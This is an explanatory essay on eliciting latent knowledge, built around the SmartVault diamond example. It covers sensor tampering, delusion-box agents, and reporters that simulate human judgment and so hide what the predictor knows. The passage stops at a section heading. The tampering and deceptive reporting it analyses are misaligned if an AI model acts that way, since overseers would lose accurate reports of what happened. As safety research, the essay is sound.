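# The limits of eliciting latent knowledge when observations are deceptive

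## The vault, the predictor and the reporter

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about facts that its overseers cannot observe. The problem's name and standard example come from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make advanced AI systems do what their developers intend. A latent variable is a fact about the world that the person asking cannot observe directly, such as whether a jewel is real. The problem is most acute when observations mislead. A camera can show a quiet room during a burglary, and a system that accurately predicts the camera's pictures may have had to work out that the burglary would happen. Sensor tampering is the usual name for any change that makes sensors show something other than what is happening.

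### The SmartVault

The standard example is a building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. Its many sensors and actuators can work together to stop very sophisticated thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

The core of that system is the predictor, a learned model that takes the camera's observations so far and a sequence of actions the vault might take, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault takes those actions. People judge how good the predicted videos look, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. A separate process, the planner, searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted video the second model rates highly. Christiano and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a brute-force search. A realistic system would search more cleverly and alternate between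 acting and observing, which they think complicates the planning without changing the argument.

Most of the plans in such a search are too complicated for a person to follow, so the design has a person judge the predicted video instead. Because the rating depends only on the video, a plan that keeps thieves out and a plan that lets them in but leaves a diamond on the screen can earn the same rating. If the deceptive plan produces the right picture more reliably, the search will pick it.

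Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes a version of this in training. A simulated thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens and leaves with the real one. The human observer sees a diamond and gives a good rating, which trains the system towards helping thieves put up such photographs. The outcome would be the same even if the system were far cleverer than the thief, because training selected only for good ratings.

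The planner scores every imagined future with the rating model it has at the moment of planning. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this "current-RF optimization" (RF stands for reward function, the rule that turns information about the world into a score). The planner gains nothing from a plan to rewrite the rating model later, because the rewritten version never scores the plan. However, it can still gain by corrupting the rating model's inputs.

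### What the predictor computes on the way to a video

Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor works as a Bayes net so that they can discuss what could be read inside it. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every setting of the variables that point to it. Multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives the probability of any complete set of values for the variables.

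Four variables are enough for a miniature vault: actions, theft, tampering and video. Arrows run from actions to theft and to tampering, and from theft and tampering to video. The net then factorises as

P(theft, tampering, video | actions) = P(theft | actions) × P(tampering | actions) × P(video | theft, tampering).

Suppose that an untampered camera shows whatever is on the pedestal and a tampered one always shows a diamond. Here are two plans, with invented numbers:

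| Plan | Chance of theft | Chance of tampering | Chance that the video shows a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt the doors | 8% | 0% | 92% |
| Send the screen a still image | 90% | 95% | 95.5% |

Under the still-image plan, the video reveals the theft only if the theft happens and the tampering fails, which has probability 0.90 × 0.05, or 4.5%. A planner that looks only at the last column prefers the still image and loses the diamond nine times in ten. But the predictor needs the other two columns to fill in the last one. The net's theft variable, which nobody checks, still has a probability of about 90% (0.855/0.955) after conditioning on a video that shows a diamond.

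The nets that Christiano and colleagues have in mind are far larger, with variables ranging from "Is the diamond in the room?" down to the voltage on a single wire, but the procedure is the same. The predictor fixes the variables it has been given (past video and planned actions), infers a joint distribution over the rest, and outputs the part that concerns future video. Christiano and colleagues do not claim that a trained neural network really works this way. They argue that a method for getting honest answers from messy real systems should also work on a tidy one, and they doubt that the mess would make honesty easier to train.

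### The reporter

Roughly speaking, the predictor first works out what is going on and then generates a video from that. The reporter is a second output, or "head", that branches off between these two stages. It takes a question in ordinary language and answers it using the internal state from which the video will be generated. In the miniature vault, it would have access to the theft variable as well as the picture.

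If the reporter answered "no" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", the raters could mark the plan down without understanding how the tampering worked. The search would then stop favouring such plans. But sharing a network does not give the two heads a common purpose. Astral Codex Ten compares them to a chess program that plays against itself, with one head rewarded when white wins and the other when black wins, both using the same knowledge of chess. How the reporter uses its access to the predictor's state depends on its own training.

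### Three kinds of deceptive observation

Christiano and colleagues list several ways a normal-looking picture can have an abnormal cause. The data may not come from the camera, the photodetectors may have failed, or the camera may be pointing at a moving picture or lifelike automata. For the vault, these fall into three cases that differ in which question would reveal them.

A thief can deceive whoever is watching through a working camera by putting a glass replica on the pedestal or a photograph in front of the lens. The honest answer to "Is the camera working?" is still "yes", so exposing the theft requires a question about the diamond. Everitt and colleagues faced this problem when defining tampering. If tampering means changing the relation between the full state of the world and the image, holding a picture up to the lens does not count, because the camera still shows whatever is in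 front of it. They instead said that tampering occurs when the relation between the features that matter to the task and the observation leaves its intended range.

A corrupted sensor itself produces false readings. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving. Asking about the sensor is enough to reveal the fault in this case.

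In a wholly simulated feed, a program generates all the footage, with no input from the room. Ring and Orseau described an abstract version, called the delusion box, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). The true observation passes through a function d before it reaches the agent, and the agent writes the code of d as part of its action. At the start, d changes nothing. Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would rewrite it. The agents are variants of AIXI, an idealised learner that considers every computable environment and that no actual computer could run.

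Suppose a reward-maximising agent assigns probability p to the box existing and expects an average reward of r without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box guarantees the maximum reward if the box exists, so it is worth at least p. Leaving the box alone is worth at most pr + (1 − p), which assumes the maximum reward whenever there is no box. The agent therefore does better by using the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 switches by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 switches by about 91%. Ring and Orseau assume that exploration has made p high enough for the argument to hold.

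An agent with a goal defined over its observations uses the box too, because it can write the observations that count as success. An agent that seeks to predict its inputs correctly also uses the box, to give itself a predictable sequence. Only the agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to keep observing the environment, since it learns nothing about the environment from inputs it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", which fairly describes their rigour.

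The SmartVault's planner most resembles the goal-seeking agent, because its score depends only on observations. The predictor chooses no actions, so the result about prediction-seeking agents does not apply to it.

The underlying idea predates the vault example. LessWrong (2020) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with an earlier argument that AIXI would take control of its own reward channel. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) later gave a small working example, in which an agent that should water tomatoes can step onto a square that transforms its observations and earn the maximum observed reward by staying there. The paper asks how the agent is supposed to distinguish this square from an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters every plant at once, since observed reward alone is not enough.

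### Two separate questions

One response to the delusion box was to score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations, as Bill Hibbard proposed in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). If the agent believes that it has merely covered its own eyes, the score stays low. Everitt and colleagues found that this approach succeeds only if the agent's internal state contains the relevant fact and the scoring function interprets that state correctly.

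The same two requirements apply to a reporter, and they can fail independently.

An honest reporter must interpret the predictor's beliefs, which in the miniature vault means reading the theft variable. Training may not produce such a reporter, because people label the training examples and judge largely by what they can see. A direct translator, which puts the predictor's beliefs into human terms, may therefore do no better in training than a human simulator, which says what a person would conclude from the video.

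An honest answer would expose the deception only if the predictor's net contains a variable for the theft and gives it the right value. The predictor may no longer need to track the diamond's location once a plan has permanently replaced the camera's feed. The process that proposed the plan may exploit a trick that the predictor does not model. Or the predictor may assign a high probability to being in a simulation, where there is no diamond to steal. In each case, the reporter could report the predictor's beliefs faithfully and the owner would still lose the diamond.

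Most of the work on ELK concerns the honesty of the reporter, and the rules under which ARC works are part of the reason.

### Proposals and counterexamples

ARC wants a training method that works in the worst case, meaning however capable the system becomes and whatever form its internal reasoning takes. This is because it worries that a method that depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could work well up to roughly human level and then fail soon afterwards, perhaps with little warning and no time to develop another. Requiring success in every case also lets researchers test an idea on paper, using a drastically simplified case, in less time than it would take to run an experiment.

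The research takes the form of a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a test case, including how the predictor works inside and how the people who label the data reason. The builder says what the desired reporter would do in that case, and the breaker responds with a bad reporter that the same training could have produced. The builder may then object that the case is incoherent or that training would have produced the desired reporter. If the objection holds, the breaker needs a new case; otherwise the builder needs a new strategy. In the opening round of the ARC report, the builder suggests training only on questions easy enough for people to be sure of the answers, and the breaker replies with the human simulator.

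A test case can be unlikely, as long as it is logically consistent and physically possible, and a strategy must work in every such case. This standard is so strict that a strategy that fails it might still work on every system anyone builds. A counterexample shows that a strategy is not guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

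The breaker works under restrictions too. The breaker cannot use arbitrary misbehaviour, such as a reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and "banana" from then on, because ordinary techniques for favouring simple models would probably remove it. Borderline questions are also excluded. To win, the breaker must show that the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows better. The last condition largely excludes cases in which the predictor has lost track of the diamond or never knew about the theft. The breaker can meet it most easily when the predictor correctly forecasts the visible consequences of an event that the reporter denies, as when the forecast shows a diamond because a convincing fake will be on the pedestal.

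## What it means for a predictor to know

To win a round, the breaker must show that the model's answer is less accurate than what the model knows. Christiano and colleagues also use this idea of knowing in the guarantee they want from a solution.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" starts with an ordinary model and its training loss, a number that measures the model's errors (for the vault, errors in the predicted video). A solution must supply a modified model that does the same job and can also answer questions in natural language. The modified model must take about as much compute to train, run about as fast, and predict about as well when it isn't being asked a question. When it is asked one, it must never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another answer.

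The requirements on cost and accuracy prevent a developer from getting honest answers by using a weaker predictor. The requirement on answers does not guarantee that they are true. If a thief has fooled both the predictor and the owner, the predictor can answer "the diamond is safe" without violating this requirement.

### The criteria for knowledge

Christiano and colleagues offer seven informal criteria for judging counterexamples. They do not claim that any criterion is necessary for knowledge, and they have no way to test whether an arbitrary system meets them. But if a model gives one answer when another is better, and all seven criteria hold, they count that as strong evidence that the model knew the better answer. A reporter would give the worse answer if, for example, it said "yes" when the owner asked "Is the camera showing what is in the room?" after a thief had substituted a recording.

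1. The question is unambiguously about something in the world, both in this case and in the relevant training examples. The source of the camera's picture qualifies.
2. The two answers are very different. "Yes" and "no" qualify, but two estimates of the diamond's weight would have to differ by much more than the uncertainty about it.
3. The fact has observable effects that the person asking roughly understands. The owner knows that a working camera would show an intruder, even if she knows nothing about video encoding.
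4. The model understands how people use the relevant words. It can predict what they would say about cameras and recordings, including in hypothetical cases. It would also answer correctly wherever people could work out the answer for themselves, if doing so lowered its loss.
5. The fact matters to the loss. If the fact had been different, the model's possible predictions would have scored very differently.
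6. Some feature of the model's computation reliably correlates with the fact, and the model predicts better because of that correlation.
7. On this particular input, the model's prediction does much better in the real world than it would have done in a world where the reporter's answer was the better one. The same feature explains the difference.

The condition about language rules out the possibility that the reporter misunderstood the question. The conditions about loss are harder to meet because training rewards the predictor only for forecasting video. Training therefore encourages it to track a hidden fact only where that fact affects the video.

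In the miniature vault with its doors bolted, learning that a theft will happen lowers the predicted chance of a diamond on screen from 100% to 0%, because the camera would show an empty pedestal. Under the still-image plan, tampering has a 95% chance of success, so learning of the theft lowers the chance of a diamond on screen only from 100% to 95%. If the tampering were certain to work, learning of the theft would not change the prediction.

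Under these criteria, a correct forecast can be evidence that the predictor knew about one part of a burglary without being evidence that it knew about another. Suppose the theft and the tampering both succeed, and the predictor has correctly forecast a diamond on the screen. Without the tampering, the screen would have shown an empty pedestal and the forecast would have failed, which is good evidence that the predictor knew about the tampering. But the screen would have shown the same diamond without the theft, so the correct forecast is no evidence that the predictor knew the diamond was gone. A breaker therefore has a stronger case against a reporter that denies the tampering than against one that denies the theft, even though the owner cares more about the theft.

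### Questions with unambiguous answers

Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to narrow elicitation, which means getting answers to questions that people already understand, in cases where the right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. The reporter does not have to explain new concepts. If something happens that people have no way to ask about, the reporter can attribute it to chance.

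They think there is a good chance this is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. Borderline cases matter less on this view, because if it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

The reporter needs to distinguish the expected causal history of an observation from any other. Suppose the sensors show people living normal lives. The expected history is that the AI met their needs, they carried on as usual, and working sensors recorded them. But the same footage could show actors trained to look happy, or the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. The reporter does not have to describe what happened instead. Christiano and colleagues would accept "it just happened by chance"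 as an answer, because the owner would at least know that the expected history was false.

The alternatives all look normal only because somebody worked to make them look that way. A video played in front of a camera could show almost anything, so it shows people going about their business only if someone made sure it would.

Christiano and colleagues test the requirement on some odd cases. In one, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says "7" because tiny machines in his brain have influenced a neuron. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the explanation, since nobody listening expected a better one. In another, Alice asks for the capital of France. Part of Bob's brain has been hollowed out, and a machine there works out the answer and makes him say "Paris". Reporting that he said it because he learned it at school would be unambiguously wrong. Alice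 had that explanation in mind, and it referred to a real mechanism in Bob's brain, even if she could not say how that mechanism works.

Another case is a predictor that represents the world as constantly changing fields and has no variable for a chair. If nobody has touched the chair, the reporter should still say that it is the same chair as a minute ago, because this explains why it looks the same. If somebody has swapped the chair for a lookalike, the reporter would be wrong to say that nothing has happened to it, even if the chair was replaced one tiny piece at a time. People could argue about whether the result is the same chair, but it clearly looks the same because someone chose matching pieces.

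In the last case, the overseers believe that miasma causes flu, while the AI's model contains viruses. Christiano and colleagues would not accept this as a counterexample, because the theory of miasma is not detailed enough to determine the right answers. Their intuition is that if ten guests fall ill after a party and miasma is the only way people explain such a pattern, the reporter should say that miasma was present, but it should not say so if someone poisoned the guests. These answers seem right for distinguishing the two histories, but the first would leave the overseers with a false theory of flu, which narrow elicitation does not promise to correct.

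It also cannot separate noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people do not understand. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone who watches a ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer, and five years later decides to devote herself to making paperclips. Nothing she can understand in that history looks wrong. They suggest comparing her with the versions of herself who watched other advertisements, almost none of whom would want the paperclips. They call this their best guess and say it needs much more work.

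### Honest answers and true answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives formal definitions where Christiano and colleagues rely on judgment. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and for the score it receives. One diagram describes how the environment works, and a second describes what the agent believes about the environment.

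An answer is truthful if it is true. It is honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the agent's own model. For a question about a variable Y, the answer y is honest if and only if, for every value ŷ that Y could take,

P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | observations).

Here P is the probability under the agent's model, and the observations are whatever the agent can see when it answers.

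Friedl and colleagues illustrate what it means to be capable under changed conditions with an agent that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The agent learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and now always shows "no wind". If readings from a different station determine its score, a capable agent stops repeating the gauge's reading and answers from its prior probability of wind, or from what the other measurements suggest.

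The jammed gauge also shows how honesty differs from truth. Suppose the agent now thinks wind is 70% likely, but the day is calm. Reporting "it is windy" would be honest but false, and the agent would be dishonest if it reported "there is no wind," even though that is true. An agent that never heard about the jam could honestly report "no wind" during a gale.

Friedl and colleagues distinguish between lacking information and having a bad model of the world, using the example of two honest football referees who depend on their linesmen. The first referee lacks information. His linesmen are right 99% of the time, and he follows them on an occasion when they are wrong. Nobody in his position could have done better. The second referee has a bad model of the world. His linesmen are always right, but he believes they have taken bribes and overrules a correct call.

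If neither problem is present, honesty and truthfulness coincide. Friedl and colleagues prove this for agents whose observations settle the answer and whose capability exceeds some threshold. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent's model gets arbitrarily close to the true one as the agent gets closer to acting optimally under every change to its environment. The true model gives the correct answer a probability of 100%, so a sufficiently capable agent's model must give it more than 50%, which makes it the agent's best guess. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision affects nothing in the environment except its score. A reporter whose answers determine which plan the vault carries out does not obviously satisfy this assumption.

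Friedl and colleagues define honesty by the best guess partly because language models usually assert facts instead of listing probabilities. They acknowledge that a question could also be a request for probabilities or for an expected value. In the vault example, if the predictor gives the diamond a 30% chance of being on the pedestal and a 14% chance of being in each of five other places, the honest answer under their definition depends on the question. It is "on the pedestal" if the owner asks where the diamond is, but "no" if she asks whether it is on the pedestal. The honest answer is also "no theft" both for a plan with a 45% chance of theft and for one with a 1% chance, so an owner who is choosing between plans should ask for the probabilities.

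The definition is stricter than ARC's guarantee in one respect. If the agent thinks one answer is 51% likely and the other 49%, only the first counts as honest under the definition. ARC's guarantee would permit either, because the agent does not unambiguously know that one is worse.

These definitions, and the impossibility theorem about training that Friedl and colleagues build on them, assume that the agent's model of the world has the same variables as the real environment. This excludes ontology mismatch, where the predictor and the human describe the world using different concepts. Friedl and colleagues themselves ask what an honest answer would be to a question about a variable with no counterpart in the agent's model. A more basic objection is that a trained network may not have beliefs at all.

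### Whether networks have beliefs

A network trained only to predict text could also track the truth, because doing so improves its predictions. Evolution similarly selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans track the truth about at least some things. Some sceptics argue that a language model does not know anything because all it does is predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it.

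Herrmann and Levinstein take this hypothesis seriously and propose four standards for deciding when an internal representation counts as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where the network ought to have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, since whoever controls the training data could use it to give a network terrible beliefs. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains why a network performs well. This criterion suits the vault example poorly, because a predictor fooled by a thief may have reasonable beliefs that are false.

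Researchers can check accuracy only on settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. Herrmann and Levinstein found that some probes (small models designed to read beliefs from a network's internal state) fell from over 80% accuracy to 40–60% when the test sentences included negations.

Coherent beliefs should roughly obey logic and probability, and should stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence. Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. A representation of "what most Westerners believe" could also pass this test. In the vault, the human simulator's answers can be as coherent as the owner's beliefs and are accurate whenever appearances are reliable, so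 accuracy and coherence cannot rule out a representation of the owner's opinion.

The uniformity standard requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. The use standard requires the representation to guide what the network does, much as ARC requires the relevant feature to improve the model's predictions. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have nothing that meets the four standards. If so, they think describing the models as having beliefs would probably not be very useful.

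In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) approaches the question through propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. He points out that finding which concepts are active in a network is not enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be a belief, a goal or a supposition. By the same reasoning, finding "the diamond is stolen" inside a predictor would not show that the predictor expects a theft, because it might be working out what would follow if there were one.

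Chalmers finds two principles in most philosophical theories of what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another. On the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those in training. On the use principle, what it represents depends on the processing and behaviour it causes. Both can support an interpretation of a network. In one experiment Chalmers discusses, researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello and found a pattern of activity that matched the colour of the piece on a particular square. When they changed the pattern from black to white, the network's moves changed to suit a white piece. Chalmers thinks this effect on the moves, together with the correlation, supports the interpretation more strongly than the correlation alone.

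Chalmers notes that most philosophers doubt either principle is sufficient alone, and that nobody is close to a complete theory. Deceptive observations are hard for both principles. If no tampering succeeded during training, a state that tracks the diamond would have carried the same information as one that tracks the diamond's picture. The use principle can distinguish the two states only if they have different effects, and the predictor outputs video. When the theft no longer affects the video, the predictor's behaviour may provide little evidence of whether a state represents the diamond or its picture.

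Chalmers proposes interpreting AI systems in terms of "generalized propositional attitudes", which do not require a mind. A thermostat, for example, can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. The category also includes representations structured like maps rather than sentences. It is broad enough for eliciting latent knowledge, which requires the predictor to have a model of the world but not to be conscious. The reporter would still have to translate that model into words.

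### Judging clear failures without a definition

Christiano and colleagues do not have a formal definition of knowledge and do not expect one until somebody solves the problem. They argue that research can meanwhile rely on human judgment of whether a model knew something, because every approach so far fails in cases where the model obviously did. They think the field will have made significant progress by the time an approach fails only in debatable cases.

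"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives an example in which the right answer is clear even though the predictor and the humans use different concepts. It is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. The predictor reasons about individual cells. The humans observe only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain these counts by objects that move, flicker or stay still. Each kind of object corresponds to an exact pattern of cells. To find the probability that an object is in a certain place, an honest reporter adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which its pattern appears there. We don't need a theory of belief to tell that a reporter with a very different answer is wrong about what the predictor expects.

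This is a good defence of the breaker's half of the game, because the breaker can specify what the invented predictor's variables stand for. The builder's half is harder to defend this way, because a claimed solution has to cover predictors whose internal states nobody can interpret with confidence. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say precisely how to translate a predictor's variables into human ones, or why we should expect such a translation to exist.

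The variables in a trained network are not labeled. Suppose a diamond disappeared from a real vault after the reporter had said it was safe. The owner would need a way to establish what the predictor had believed before she could tell whether a different reporter would help. The predictor's beliefs are obvious in invented examples, but that does not give her a way to establish them in a real case.

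## Two reporters that give the same answers in training

People can train a reporter only on questions whose answers they can judge. Christiano and colleagues argue that such training cannot distinguish the direct translator, which reports the predictor's beliefs, from the human simulator, which reports what a person would believe. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened but disagree when something has fooled people, which is when the vault's owner most needs the right answer.

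### Two computations on two Bayes nets

Both reporters have to answer in the owner's terms, so Christiano and colleagues model her as a second Bayes net. Her net has variables for the things she thinks about, such as where the diamond is and whether anyone broke in. To label a training case, she looks at the first part of the video, the vault's actions, and the video that followed. She infers how likely each value of each variable is, then answers the question using the relevant variables.

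The predictor's variables may differ from the owner's. The predictor might have one for every point in space, recording what is at that point, while the owner might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator would search the points until it finds the diamond, then check which of the owner's locations contains that point.

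In symbols, let z be a complete set of values for the predictor's variables, and let f be the function that converts z into values for the owner's variables. The direct translator's probability for a state of affairs h is the total probability of every z that converts to h:

P(h) = Σ P_predictor(z | first video, actions), summed over every z for which f(z) = h.

Christiano and colleagues picture f as two steps, one from the predictor's variables to reality and one from reality to the owner's variables.

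The human simulator ignores everything in the predictor's state except the video so far, the actions and the forecast of the rest of the video. It then runs the owner's inference on those:

P(h) = Σ P_predictor(v | first video, actions) × P_owner(h | first video, actions, v), summed over every possible continuation v of the video.

Here the predictor supplies only a forecast of the picture, and all the interpretation comes from the owner's net.

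In the Game of Life example, the direct translator looks for an object's exact pattern of live cells. The human simulator reduces each possible history of the grid to its block counts, works out which objects people would infer from those counts, and averages over the histories. It treats two histories with the same counts alike, even if only one contains the object.

### A fake on the pedestal

Suppose the owner initially assigns a 95% probability to no theft, 4% to a theft that leaves an empty pedestal on camera, and 1% to a theft in which the thief leaves a perfect fake. (The numbers are invented.) The planner proposes a long list of actions that she cannot understand, so reading it does not change these probabilities. The predictor forecasts a video that shows a diamond.

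| What happened | Owner, before the video | Owner, after the video | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 95% | 99% | 3% |
| Theft, empty pedestal on camera | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Theft, perfect fake on camera | 1% | 1% | 97% |

A diamond on the screen rules out the empty pedestal. The human simulator therefore puts the chance that the diamond is safe at 0.95/(0.95 + 0.01) = 0.95/0.96, or about 99%, and answers "yes" when the owner asks whether the diamond is still there. The predictor has modeled the plan's effects and predicts that it will end with a fake on the pedestal, so it puts the chance that the diamond is safe at 3%. The direct translator uses that probability and answers "no".

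Making the owner more suspicious would not fix this. If she started with a 20% chance of a fake and a 76% chance of no theft, the human simulator would report 0.76/0.96, or about 79%, and would still answer "yes". It would report the same 79% for every plan she could not follow that ended with a diamond on the screen, whether or not the diamond was real. If she ranked plans by these answers, she would again be ranking them by their pictures, and the planner would again gain from tampering.

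### Equal loss on every case people can judge

In the simplest strategy, a weak AI operates the vault during training, so people can understand each plan from the video and the actions. The weak AI sometimes tampers with the sensors, but only in obvious ways, such as turning the camera to face the wall.

The human simulator always gives the owner's answer. The direct translator gives the predictor's answer, which is the same in these cases because the owner and the predictor are both right. Any loss that depends only on the question, the answer and the owner's label is therefore equal for the two reporters, and adding more cases of this kind would change both losses by the same amount.

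Tests on cases that people can check also can't distinguish the two kinds of reporter. If a reporter catches every attempt at tampering in a thousand such cases, its record is equally good evidence for either kind.

Both reporters fit the training data equally well, so which one training produces depends on the inductive bias of gradient descent, the method that repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to lower its loss. Inductive bias is a method's tendency to settle on some solutions and not others. Christiano and colleagues see some reason for hope, because the predictor already represents what is going on, and translating that representation may be the most natural way to answer questions. But the labels came from a person who watched videos, so simulating that person is, in a sense, the correct account of how the labels were produced.

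The predictor probably also contains a model of people, since people appear in the world it predicts. A reporter that shares parameters with it could reuse that model. Christiano and colleagues don't make reuse their main worry, because a reporter could also learn to model people on its own, and a method that only prevented reuse wouldn't stop that.

### One kind of labelling error breaks the tie

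Now suppose the owner labels a million cases, and in ten of them a thief swaps in a fake that fools her, although the predictor expected the swap. The direct translator disagrees with her on those ten labels, while the human simulator matches all of them because it gives the answer she would give, including her mistakes. The two reporters differ in only one case in 100,000, but a process that only minimised loss would end up with the human simulator.

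Each error can add much more to the loss if the reporter gives probabilities. One common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reporter gave to the labelled answer. If the owner labels the fake diamond "safe", the loss is about 0.01 for the human simulator, which gave that answer 99%, and about 3.5 for the direct translator, which gave it 3%.

Random slips matter less. If the owner occasionally presses the wrong button, neither reporter can predict when, so both lose the same amount on average. The human simulator has an advantage only on errors that can be predicted from what the owner could see.

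Christiano and colleagues note that Eliezer Yudkowsky had already discussed essentially this problem, with more emphasis on imperfect data. In his view, the best possible account of the labels will always involve the person who gave them, and a sufficiently powerful learner will find it. They give imperfect data less attention because both reporters would fit even perfect labels equally well. They also argue that if a training method had an inductive bias towards the direct translator, it could tolerate some labelling errors. If the bias could outweigh 50 errors, for example, training would favour the direct translator with ten errors in the data and the human simulator with sixty. They would like to know how large this margin can get before deciding whether label quality is a serious obstacle.

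Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce a human simulator's advantage in training, one of which is to stop asking the reporter to match human answers exactly. A training process could generate an alternative to each of the reporter's answers and penalize the reporter only when the person judging is confident that its answer is worse. A human simulator would then gain nothing by copying people's arbitrary choices of wording or emphasis. This works poorly for probabilities, though. If the diamond stays in the room and the reporter had given that a 10% chance, few people could say that its answer was unambiguously worse than 90%. Christiano and colleagues think training can avoid this problem by having the reporter describe one definite outcome at a time, drawn from the predictor's distribution.

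Another suggestion is to train an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong. People could then leave many cases unlabelled, as long as they remained confident about enough of the others. A critic needs to predict both the truth and what people will think, and Christiano and colleagues expect a system that can do both to find people's mistakes fairly easily. The critic can help only where people recognise a mistake once it points the mistake out.

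The number of labels also matters. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the direct translator, and the error rate is well below 1 in 10,000, the data will probably contain no errors. But sharing parameters with the predictor is a dangerous way to reduce the number of examples needed, since it could also make the human simulator easier to learn.

With a billion examples, the error rate might have to be one in a billion, and checking every label that carefully would be expensive. Christiano and colleagues suggest looking for the few examples that have an unusually large influence on how the reporter answers in confusing cases, then rechecking or discarding them. This seems promising if errors are rare and the inductive bias already favors the honest reporter, but rechecking a label won't help if the same trick fools everyone who checks it.

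### The set-up of the impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues state both problems, the tie and the labelling errors, as theorems about agents trained on an evaluator's judgments. The evaluator can be a person or any other mechanism that checks answers. They call an agent that gives the answer the evaluator believes to be true an "evaluation simulator". The human simulator is one example.

Their diagram of the environment has variables for the hidden fact, the agent's answer and the evaluator's verdict. For the vault, arrows would run from the theft to the video and from the video to the verdict. The score is 1 if the answer matches the verdict and 0 if it doesn't. No arrow runs from the theft to the score, because developers cannot give feedback that depends directly on something they cannot observe.

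A shift in the environment replaces the probability table of one or more variables. For example, thieves with perfect fakes might become common. Developers can normally train on only a small part of the full set of distributions that such shifts can produce.

A training strategy consists of a score that depends only on what the developers observe, a procedure for collecting data from the available distributions, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent and the data into a trained agent. Friedl and colleagues define an agent broadly, as a rule that specifies how to answer under each distribution. They say their results also cover systems that aren't agents in the everyday sense, such as a model built only to answer questions. An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if it gets the highest possible expected score on every one of them.

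Training is ambiguous between two goals if, on every training distribution, exactly the same ways of answering are best for both. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. If she labels every training example correctly, the goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" fit her labels equally well. The two goals require different answers on code written to hide a bug from her.

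Their central lemma follows quickly from these definitions. Suppose training is ambiguous between the intended goal and another goal, and that pursuing the other goal leads to very poor results by the intended standard on some distribution outside training. An agent that pursues the other goal perfectly everywhere also does what is best for the intended goal on the training distributions, so it counts as robustly capable there. A strategy that may output any robustly capable agent may therefore output this one, which does very badly by the intended standard on the distribution outside training.

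### When correct feedback rewards honesty

The theorems do not rule out getting honesty from feedback altogether. If the evaluator can always check the truth, an agent does best by giving its best guess, even when it turns out to be wrong. Friedl and colleagues compare the agent to a football referee. An infallible video official checks every call after the match. If the referee's reward depends on how many calls he gets right, he should make the call he thinks is most likely to be correct.

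When a sufficiently capable agent's observations settle a question, its honest answer is true. The proof of this result also shows what determines how capable the agent must be. It measures capability by the agent's regret δ, the expected score the agent loses compared with the best possible policy. The error in each probability table of the agent's model is at most a constant times δ. To find the probability of the hidden fact, the proof multiplies entries from the tables of all the variables that lead to it and adds up the errors. The total error is still at most a constant times δ, so if δ is small enough, the total stays below one half and the true answer remains the agent's best guess.

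The constant grows with the number of variables and the number of values each can take, so an agent in a more complicated world needs lower regret for the same guarantee. The theorem also covers only "almost all" environments that meet certain conditions. One is that no single policy is best under every distribution, since otherwise an agent could do well without learning how the environment works.

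### From a possible simulator to a certain one

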